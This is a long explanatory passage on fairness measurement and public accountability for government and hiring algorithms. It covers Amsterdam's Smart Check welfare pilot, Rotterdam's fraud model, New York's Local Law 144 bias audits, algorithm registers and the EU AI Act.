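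The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which institutions rarely do before they automate a task. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern.

The team then reweighted the training records so that some cases counted more than others while the model learned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the records contain 100 people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whom merited investigation, and 100 with a Western nationality, 40 of whom did. The developers could count each of the 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25 cases, so that both sets add up to 50. For Western applicants, they would give the extra weight to the 40 who merited investigation. Nationality would then be unrelated to the outcome in the weighted records, and the model would be less likely to use facts that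 reveal it. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions.

After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, which was the measure the city had chosen. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Such conflicts between measures are hard to avoid when base rates differ. The team did not try to correct the bias against men, which remained. The first version had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened this gap. The city didn't notice because it had not compared applicants with and without children.

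Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing one characteristic at a time could leave people with certain combinations of characteristics worse off. For example, in four equally large groups, the false positive share could be 5% for Dutch women and migrant men but 15% for Dutch men and migrant women. Women, men, Dutch people and migrants would each average 10%, so separate checks of sex and nationality would show no disparity.

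### What happened in the pilot

The pilot ran from April to July 2023, according to the city's entry in the national algorithm register, or from June to August, according to Lighthouse Reports. The model screened nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The bias had reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

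Accounts of the model's performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance of finding an application that merited investigation barely changed. Openresearch.amsterdam, a site that documents the city's research projects, reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Lighthouse Reports' account is more credible because the organization published the underlying counts, whereas the city's summary gives no figures.

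Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. A model trained on records in which half the cases merit investigation will produce scores that are too high for a population in which few do. If 7% of real applications merited investigation, and they otherwise resembled those in the records, an application scoring 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of meriting investigation. Flagging people at that level amounts to treating a missed case as about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. Probably no one at the city would have chosen that ratio deliberately.

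A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it doesn't easily explain why the bias reversed. Chance may be part of the explanation. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points, so there might be no real gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, the city would have needed about 3,200 people of each sex. At the pilot's pace, reaching that number would have taken roughly another year. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing.

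In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He had required certainty that the model would not unintentionally discriminate, but the city's evaluators considered their bias analysis inconclusive. A pilot of 1,600 applications could never have provided that certainty. The requirement put the burden of proof on those who wanted to use the model, which is reasonable when a wrong flag can delay money that somebody needs for rent.

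### What the Participation Council opposed

The Participation Council was an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others representing people who depend on the city's support. In late 2021, the Smart Check team gave it a detailed presentation on the model's purpose, data and variables, the bias analysis and the changes to caseworkers' work. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, says the council wanted to know whether the system would be to her "advantage or disadvantage". The members were still not persuaded after two more meetings, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

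According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected that variables such as year of birth made the model discriminatory. It also thought that processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate, and said in its letter that about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Finally, it objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

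The developers fixed the problem with birth year by removing age from the model, along with some other variables. But the objections about proportionality and democratic control would apply to any model that scored every applicant, however fair its results. The reported advice did not dispute the false positive share or ask for a different measure. The council gave this advice two months before the city discovered how often the first version wrongly flagged migrants, so it was not a reaction to that result.

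The council also did not ask the city to stop investigating applicants, though its members had long considered the existing process discriminatory too. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, the constant demand for documents and officials' distrust of recipients.

The city could partly answer the objection about proportionality. Caseworkers already checked every application, and the model looked for serious mistakes as well as fraud, so the 3% understates what it might have found. But this doesn't address the objection about democratic control. Members of the elected city council learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, just before the pilot and after the city had worked on it for years. Council member Elisabeth IJmker felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them to decide.

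De Koning thinks the Participation Council would never have approved the project, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. Better safeguards may not persuade other benefit recipients either. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a right of appeal slightly increased trust in AI but did not change their basic rejection of it.

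The council had more influence over the model than participants had in most of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. But it could not decide whether the city would use the model. The members stopped taking part about six months after the first presentation, and the city continued without them.

In January 2024, the city council abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) explains that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly. It doesn't mention Smart Check, and the timing alone is no evidence of a connection. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025), recipients or their organizations hold at least six of up to twelve seats on a new Advisory Council. But an earlier ordinance from Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) bars former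 members of the Participation Council from joining, so the people who learned to question Smart Check can't use that experience on the new council.

### What outsiders could check

Anyone could look up Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, a public register of government algorithms. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists the types of data, who checks flagged applications, and the impact assessments. The city claims there that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the entry doesn't name a fairness measure or give any figures, so residents couldn't interpret or check the claim. The entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, now lists the system as out of use, but it still contains the claim and omits the pilot's results.

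In early 2023, Lighthouse Reports filed a public records request, and Amsterdam immediately handed over the requested records. Reporters eventually obtained the code, extensive documentation and several versions of the model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* attributes this openness to the city's confidence that it had designed a fair system.

European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests that officials ran on the records, and the officials sent back the totals. For groups defined by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood, these showed how many people the model had correctly flagged, wrongly flagged, correctly not flagged and wrongly not flagged. Lighthouse Reports published the totals, so anyone can now calculate measures that the city did not choose. The journalists discovered the disadvantage for parents from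 these totals.

Readers can also check some of the percentages against each other. The model flagged 34.58% of Dutch applicants, and 39.60% of those flags were wrong. Multiplying the two gives 13.69%, which matches the published false positive share of 13.70% apart from rounding.

Such checks cannot show that the totals accurately describe real applicants. Lighthouse Reports had to trust officials to run the tests honestly, though it saw no sign that they had altered any numbers. The city could not reproduce its own division of the records into training and test data. Some results for the reweighted model also differed from the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same. Outsiders could not check whether an application labelled "investigation-worthy" deserved that label.

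### Rotterdam's unused test

Reporters had a much harder time in Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud. The model's 315 inputs included age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Investigators examined about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year.

Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes a script in Rotterdam's code that could test whether the model gave certain groups too many high scores. The city confirmed that nobody had used the script. Rotterdam also said that similar internal assessments later found bias, and that it suspended the model because it could not eliminate that bias. By the time officials tested for bias, the model had already selected thousands of people for investigation.

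Feathers recounts in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that getting the material took nearly two years, including a year of negotiations for the model file and other technical documents. Rotterdam refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts summarizing it instead. But the city accidentally included the actual records, without names, in the file with the charts.

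With the model and these records, the journalists could compare how often the model flagged different groups. They could also change facts about people and run the model again. When they changed the records so that everyone spoke poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when everyone spoke good Dutch. But they did not have the results of the investigations, so they could not calculate each group's error rates, as they later did in Amsterdam, or tell whether the groups flagged most often had more irregularities.

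### Competing lessons

Amsterdam's decision to stop is evidence that measurement can restrain an institution. The city announced what it would look for in the pilot, found that the model fell short and ended the project before it affected many people. Groot Wassink later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticized him for it. Mill expected this kind of pressure to affect people who must account for their conduct. In April 2024, the city council agreed with the decision.

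But the city held only the model to this standard. After measuring bias in the experiment, it ended it and returned screening to the caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. This did not make the ordinary process fairer. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that returning to a biased process is also a decision. Amsterdam has promised a report on caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

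Critics can also argue that the measurements helped the city override opponents of the project. After the Participation Council advised it to stop, the city continued for another 20 months. It estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. De Koning said of the successful reweighting, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." If the pilot had also produced equal false positive shares, the city would probably have kept the model, even though equal shares would not have answered the council's objections about proportionality and democratic control.

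The city has since used the project as an example of citizen participation. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* praises the council's "valuable input" without mentioning that the council advised stopping the project. The fuller account on the same site reports this advice and credits the council with drawing attention to concerns that the city's politicians later shared. That may be true, but the stated reason for stopping was the uncertain bias analysis, not the council's objection to scoring applicants at all.

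The criticism and the praise are compatible. The fairness figures gave the city a good reason to drop a model that failed its test, but they could not show whether the city should score applicants. IJmker thinks such questions belong to politics and ethics. The Staatscommissie, a Dutch state commission, similarly warned in 2026 that institutions often present data-driven profiling as a technical choice, without an explicit democratic decision about whether it is desirable.

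Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, doubts that choosing a better fairness measure would be enough. Her *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), commissioned by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, examines whether quantitative methods can detect and prevent discrimination. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the university magazine Cursor, she explains that these methods can measure how many more men than women a hiring algorithm selects. They can't determine whether there is a good reason for the difference, which population to compare it with, or what it means for the women who lose out.

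Weerts also criticizes developers who optimize a model's performance and simply add a requirement such as equal selection. A model can meet the requirement in many ways, some of which do not serve its purpose. Amsterdam's reweighting is open to this criticism. It nearly equalized the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants, but it could not show whether the difference in the old records came from prejudice, trouble with Dutch forms or something else, and these causes call for different remedies.

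In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a complete ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). Weerts partly agrees, but thinks careful use should be possible in some cases. She also questions whether developing and maintaining a model, with all the experts required, is worth the effort when the same effort might prevent fraud in the first place. De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam could put such effort into an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

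## Laws that make institutions publish fairness measures

Amsterdam's officials chose to measure Smart Check's fairness, while Rotterdam never ran the test in its own code. A legislature can remove this choice by requiring institutions to calculate and publish a fairness measure. The New York City Council did this for hiring software with *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city has enforced since July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

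Under the law, an employer may use a covered hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city. Even if people can read and check the posted figures, publishing them may change nothing unless someone has to act on them. So a disclosure law must require someone to respond to a bad result, as well as make the figures legible and verifiable.

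### Which tools the law covers

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or classify people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the rule that the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) adopted in 2023, this means that the employer does one of three things:

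- relies on the software's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

Suppose two employers license the same software. The first gives the software's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25%, so that employer needs an audit. The second gives the score and the interview 40% each and references 20%, and needs no audit because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. Applicants can't see these weights. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and *Null Compliance* points out that outsiders have no formal way to challenge the decision.

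The law also leaves out the earliest stage of recruitment. DCWP's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that employers don't need an audit for software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply. Lundgard's hypothetical job platform could therefore overlook every disabled candidate in its résumé search without affecting any audit.

### Calculating an impact ratio

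The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, comparing rates only within the same set of categories. In the rule's worked example for combined categories, white men have the highest rate, with 215 of 412 selected. The software also selects 75 of 164 Black women. Their impact ratio is

(75 ÷ 164) ÷ (215 ÷ 412) = 45.7% ÷ 52.2% ≈ 0.88

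The only ratio below 0.8 in this example is the one for Native American women. The software selects 7 of 17, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

Auditors may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Native American women make up 0.7% of the 2,571 people in the example, so an auditor could omit their ratio, the only one below 0.8. The summary would still have to give the reason for the omission, the number of applicants in the category and their selection rate. A reader who knew the formula could calculate the missing ratio from these figures, but few job seekers would know to do this.

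The 2% limit protects poorly against unreliable figures because it depends on a group's share of the data rather than its size. Another example in the rule has only 168 applicants, four of whom are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. They make up 2.4% of the total, so the auditor has to publish a ratio for them. But in an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough to reveal a moderate gap. A minimum number of people would make more sense.

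### Who is missing from the audit

The required categories don't include age or disability. The first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. An employer could use such software and still publish excellent ratios for sex and race. Similarly, if a timed test doesn't work with a screen reader, the published ratios won't show that blind applicants are failing it.

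The ratios also exclude people whose sex or ethnicity the employer doesn't know. The summary has to state how many there are, which is 250 in the rule's first example. DCWP doesn't let auditors infer anyone's group from names or other data. This avoids the errors and privacy problems of guessing, but the posted ratio may be misleading if people who decline to answer fare differently from the rest.

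Employers can also pool their records with those of other companies that use the same tool. Suppose an employer's software advances 20 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women, so its own ratio is 0.5. At the other companies in the pool, it advances 990 of 4,950 men and 990 of 4,950 women. The pooled rates are 20.2% for men and 20% for women, so the employer can post a ratio of 0.99. Pooling makes sense if the aim is to test the tool, but an applicant who reads the ratio on one employer's website will probably think it describes that employer.

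An auditor who thinks there are too few records for a statistically significant audit may use test data instead. DCWP hasn't defined "statistically significant", and its only requirement for test data is that the summary explain where they came from and why the auditor used them.

### What a reader can check

The summary must include the number of applicants in each category as well as the ratios, so readers can at least check the arithmetic. Doing so reveals an inconsistency in the city's own example. One table lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the software selected 204. Another divides Hispanic applicants by sex and lists selections of 90 out of 205 men and 82 out of 190 women, a total of 172 out of 395. Thirteen applicants of unknown sex could explain the difference in the number of applicants, but not the 32 additional selections. Using the second table's figures would lower the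 ratio for Hispanic applicants from 0.97 to 0.84.

Someone who saw only the ratios could not have noticed this. But the public can't tell from the counts which table is wrong, whether the employer left out inconvenient records, or whether it still uses the same version of the software, and has to rely on the auditor for those answers.

An auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop the tool. These conditions exclude obvious conflicts of interest, but the city doesn't approve or list auditors, and employers or vendors can choose their own. Most employers lease their software, so neither they nor their auditors typically have direct access to the model's workings or training data, according to *Null Compliance*. Auditors can calculate a ratio without this access, but if it is low, they can't easily find out why.

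### What 155 job seekers could find

*Null Compliance* tested whether people could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, looking through its website and job listings as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything they had missed.

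| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. About 95% of the 391 employers had posted no audit, but nobody knows how many of them broke the law, because nobody knows how many used a tool that the law covers. The 18 posted audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers used such a tool, but 9% if 200 did. The researchers call this problem "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is compliance or a violation.

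If the students found no audit report, the employer may not use such software, or may have decided that the law's definition doesn't cover the software it uses. It may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have put the report where the students didn't look. It may also have paid for an audit and then decided not to publish the results. If the students found no notice, the employer may also have sent it by email or post, which the law allows.

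Twenty-three of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had complied by not using them for jobs in New York City. Its answer is evidence that the law changed at least one employer's behavior, but it doesn't show whether applicants were treated more fairly.

Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and declined to publish it, so selective publication could explain the difference. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of the reports contain a low ratio. If all 50 employers with good results publish but only 2 of the others do, 50 of the 52 published reports will have no low ratio. The researchers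 can't prove that employers withheld bad results, and employers who buy audits may also choose better software. They found that one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, but the employer may have stopped using the tool.

The reports also omitted 20% of the ratios because the groups were below the 2% limit. Most of these ratios concerned indigenous groups.

### Reports that job seekers can't use

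The students often clicked through 17 to 19 pages without finding anything. When they thought they had found an audit report, they were right only 31% of the time, because companies' websites also contain privacy notices, diversity reports and other kinds of audits. One employer posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

The reports were mostly tables, and none explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Like the users of the FairAware dashboard, an applicant might find the lowest number in a table without understanding what it compares. She would also need to know that the ratio describes one stage of hiring, that it may come from other companies' records, and that it doesn't show whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

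Even an applicant who understands all this has little to gain from it. The rule requires employers to explain how to request another selection process, but it expressly doesn't require them to provide one, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes this as a right to opt out. Unless another law helps her, for instance because she has a disability, her alternative is not to apply. She also can't compare the tool with the people who would otherwise judge her application, since no law makes employers disclose the biases of human reviewers.

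### One violation or seventeen

DCWP enforces the law mostly in response to complaints, and it asks people who complain for the name and type of the tool. But an applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know that one was used, so employers that successfully hide their software are less likely to face complaints.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined how this system worked from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. The auditors made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of those calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

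DCWP reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff later reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies posted the results. These aren't legal findings, and a company could have more than one potential violation. But the large difference shows that even the agency in charge had trouble judging from the published documents whether companies had complied. According to the Comptroller, DCWP hadn't used its own procedure for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

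The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore can't show how many employers should have posted an audit and didn't. DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the agency relies on complaints, which are rare and often misdirected, so it would be unlikely to see much evidence even if non-compliance were widespread.

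Former DCWP commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga had already told the city council, in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when it took on the law. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year. A large employer may fear that less than a discrimination lawsuit based on its own published figures.

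The sources disagree about whether DCWP can investigate without a complaint. *Null Compliance* holds that the law gives it no power to do so, while the Comptroller concluded that the law allows it but DCWP rarely does it. DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, monitor whether employers renew their audits and ask some of them to demonstrate their tools. It declined to look into why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violators nobody has complained about. The changes it accepted should therefore improve how it deals with employers it already knows about more than its ability to find others.

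### Enforcement in 2026

The city has not published a new rule since the Comptroller's report. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the official page on the law, still offered only the 2023 rule and the 2023 answers to common questions. The New York City Council did pass *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study could inform a better law, but it doesn't give applicants anything to use now.

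Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, told the council in May that DCWP's authorized staff had risen to a record 561. Levine, who became commissioner around the start of the year, listed recent actions over delivery workers' pay, work schedules and hidden fees, but none under Local Law 144. He was describing the agency's successes and would probably have mentioned a major case against an employer under that law, though a budget speech isn't a complete record of enforcement.

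In *Remarks as Prepared*, an April speech about companies that use personal data to set prices and wages, Levine (2026) also rejected "more disclosure or so-called transparency tools" as the solution to large differences in power. He prefers clear rules, such as New York's minimum pay of more than $22 an hour for delivery workers. A pay floor benefits workers even if they don't understand the algorithm that assigns deliveries.

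The city could similarly forbid tools with an impact ratio below 0.8. This would make someone act on the number, but the ratio is a worse basis for a legal minimum than an hourly wage. A tool that checks for a skill the job requires might fail, and a tool that picks applicants at random would probably pass. An employer could also comply by inviting more people from one group to interviews and then rejecting them. And with only 17 people in a group, a single decision could determine whether a tool was legal.

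### What legal force a low ratio has

Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to change or stop using a tool with a low ratio. DCWP's guidance refers employers to discrimination law instead. In the United States, an employer can break the law without intending to discriminate if a hiring practice has a "disparate impact", meaning that it excludes one group much more often than another. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.

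Federal guidelines have long used the four-fifths convention to decide when a difference deserves scrutiny. A tool may discriminate with an impact ratio of 0.85 and not with a ratio of 0.75, but a low ratio gives investigators a reason to ask whether the tool measures something the job requires. This is a question about validity, which the ratio doesn't measure. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) considers it the central question for any screening device. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

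The federal government has largely withdrawn its support for such cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that a June 2026 federal memo went further and argued that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment.

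Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and neither an order nor a memo can repeal the statute, so rejected applicants can still sue. New York City's human rights law also covers disparate impact, and DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city commission that enforces that law. A low ratio on an employer's website can therefore still serve as evidence in a private or local case, but the EEOC is now much less likely to act on it.

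The designers of Local Law 144 relied partly on the threat of federal enforcement to make employers choose fairer tools. After the federal retreat, employers may be more willing to publish low ratios if they no longer expect a federal investigation, but they also have less reason to improve them. Private lawyers can still read the audits, so the risk that made some employers hide their results remains. A legislature could reduce that risk by protecting employers that publish a low ratio and promptly correct the problem. No federal agency had offered such protection at the time of the *Null Compliance* study.

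### Registers of government algorithms

Most other disclosure duties concern governments' own systems, and they usually produce descriptions instead of fairness measures.

| Duty | What the public can see | Must it include a fairness measure? | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 35 | A yearly list of algorithmic tools that city agencies report | No | Nothing |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Descriptions of government algorithms | No | Nothing |
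| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Descriptions of tools that central government uses | No | Nothing |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Answers to a questionnaire and an impact level from I to IV | No | Stricter safeguards at higher levels |
| EU AI Act, once its high-risk rules apply | Entries on high-risk systems, with summaries of public bodies' impact assessments | No | Companies and public bodies must deal with risks, and regulators can order corrections |

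A list can still be valuable, because residents can't ask about a system they have never heard of. New York's list also includes tools that Local Law 144 does not cover. For instance, City & State (2023) describes a model that the city's child welfare agency uses to choose which investigations get an extra review. State auditors found in 2023 that the agency had taken steps to address possible bias in its tools, although no formal city oversight system required it to.

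The list is only as complete as the agencies' reports. In 2026, state auditors again examined the city's AI governance, and Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) names the city's reliance on agencies to report their own tools as one of the problems. The city replied that its March list included a record number of tools. Agencies may be reporting more thoroughly or using more tools, and nobody can tell which without an independent count. Agencies may also omit tools by mistake, as Seattle's staff did when they failed to recognize that their surveillance technologies used algorithms.

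In the Dutch register, Amsterdam could claim that Smart Check treated groups more equally without giving any figures. The British standard requires more technical detail. Since 2024, central government departments have had to publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. Each record has a short summary for general readers and a longer section for specialists on the data, the model's performance and the risks. This suits people who want to understand what a tool does but leave the checking to experts. But the duty comes from government policy, not statute, and departments can describe a tool's performance without comparing groups. For example, a department could report that a model is 90% accurate without disclosing that it is 95% accurate for one group and 70% for another.

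### A questionnaire with consequences

Canada's federal government attaches consequences to the disclosures it requires from departments. Before a department uses an automated system to make or support decisions about people, it must complete a questionnaire about the system's purpose, data, likely effects and safeguards. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four impact levels, and the department publishes the results.

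The level determines what the department has to do. A system may make decisions without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person has to make the final decision at levels III and IV. Outside experts have to review systems from level II upward. Even an applicant who cannot follow the whole questionnaire can understand that a level III system is not allowed to reject her application by itself.

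The questionnaire is weak because the department that wants the system also answers the questions. A raw score of 55% would put a project in level III, but good answers about safeguards can lower the score enough to move it to level II, where no person has to make the final decision. Readers can check whether the published answers justify the level, and experts may notice implausible answers, but neither can easily verify what the department says about its own data. The score measures how much damage a system could do, not how its errors are distributed among groups. A department must test for unintended bias, but the questionnaire doesn't give the public a figure like the impact ratio to compare from year to year.

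### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to companies as well as governments. Its strictest rules concern "high-risk" systems, which include many that screen job applicants, rate people's credit or help decide who gets public benefits. These rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for these uses. There is no evidence yet of how well they work.

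The Act will make developers document how accurately a high-risk system works for the groups it is meant for, and how they tested it for discrimination. Regulators get this documentation, and the institutions that use the system get a shorter version. The public gets only an entry in an EU database that describes the system and its purpose. A welfare claimant could learn from the database that her city uses a certain model, but not how often the model wrongly flags people like her. Entries about policing, migration and border control go into a part of the database that the public can't see.

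Public bodies also have to register when they use a high-risk system, but private employers don't. A job applicant in Paris could therefore look up a hiring tool without finding out which companies use it. An applicant in New York can look for an audit on an employer's website but has no central list of tools.

The Act deals better with institutions that exempt themselves. A developer may conclude that a system in a listed category isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow administrative task. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile people. A developer that uses the exception has to record its reasons and register the system anyway. The European Commission proposed dropping this registration requirement, but the amendments kept it. If New York had a similar rule, employers that considered their software exempt would have to say so publicly, and researchers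 could tell them apart from employers that use no such software.

Before using a high-risk system, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must also assess its effects on fundamental rights. Banks that rate people's credit and insurers that price life or health insurance must do the same. The assessment must identify the people affected, the harms they might suffer and what the institution will do if those harms occur. The institution sends the results to a regulator, and public bodies add a summary to the database. Most private employers don't have to do this assessment.

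This duty requires institutions to think about harms that a fairness measure can miss, such as weeks without money during an investigation. It doesn't require them to choose a fairness measure, involve the people affected or let outsiders repeat any calculation. An institution could state in its summary that it had "considered" the risk of discrimination, and that claim would be as hard to check as Amsterdam's in the Dutch register.

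But the Act is stronger than Local Law 144 on the third test. A developer that finds its system doesn't meet the requirements must correct or withdraw it, and an institution must stop using a system it has reason to think endangers people's rights. Regulators can demand the documentation, test systems and order changes. The public would depend on regulators to use these powers, and New York's experience shows that an agency without enough expertise may overlook violations in documents that are already public.

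### Sensitive data for bias testing

Institutions need data on ethnicity and other sensitive traits to compare groups, but European data protection law generally restricts its use. The AI Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias. This exception originally applied only to developers of high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendments extended it to other systems and to the institutions that use them. Using the data must still be strictly necessary, so the exception doesn't apply if anonymous or artificial data would work as well. The institution must limit who can see the data and may not pass it on.

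The Act also requires the institution to delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if the permitted storage period ends. This prevents a permanent record of people's ethnicity or health, but it makes later checks harder. If a city deleted the data after reporting that it had equalized its error rates across groups, an outside auditor could not repeat the calculation. The city could avoid this by having the auditor check the result before deletion and by keeping the totals for each group, as long as the groups are large enough that the totals don't identify anyone.

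## What democratic oversight of institutions requires

Democratic oversight is the power of the public, or of bodies answerable to it, to demand information from an institution, judge its conduct, and correct or stop what it does. A regulator, an auditor or a journalist may discover that a benefits office wrongly flags honest people in one group twice as often as in another, but the discovery may change nothing unless someone can make the office respond. Elected councils and parliaments, and the regulators they create, have such powers. Judges are answerable to the public in a weaker sense. Voters seldom choose them, but they explain their decisions publicly and apply laws that legislatures can usually change.

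Institutions often offer something weaker than democratic oversight, such as a promise that a person will check each decision. In November 2026, The Independent reported that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had told Parliament about a live test of a model that helps select claims for review. The claims are for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department says staff will make all the decisions.

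A caseworker can correct a mistake about the claimant whose file she is reading. But if she sees only the claims the model selects for review, she can't tell whether it selects disabled people too often. She also can't undo the review, which takes up an honest claimant's time and worries them, and she doesn't decide whether the department should use the model.

Internal ethics reviewers can examine a whole system, but they work for the institution whose project they assess. Rotterdam's staff had a script for detecting bias but never ran it, and nobody outside the institution could require them to. User participation brings in outsiders but often gives them no power. Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city to drop Smart Check, but the city went ahead with the pilot.

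### Who chose the purpose and who built the system

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows why overseers have to look beyond the software. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 for adults who couldn't support themselves, and about 8 million people now receive R370 a month (roughly $23). The social security agency checks applicants automatically against government databases and bank records. In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria ruled these checks unlawful.

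In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the judge, Twala (2025), noted that more than 18.3 million people qualified for the grant but the government had budgeted for only 10.5 million. Twala concluded that the checks served to keep the number of recipients down. If everyone who qualified applied and the checks made no mistakes, the money would run out. Someone overseeing the system would ask how often the checks wrongly reject people, but someone overseeing the institution would also ask why the budget left out more than 7.8 million people who qualified.

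Institutions often use systems they didn't build. A welfare office can decide what happens to people whom a model flags, but the vendor may control the model, its training data and its updates. If overseers have power over only the office or only the vendor, each can blame the other.

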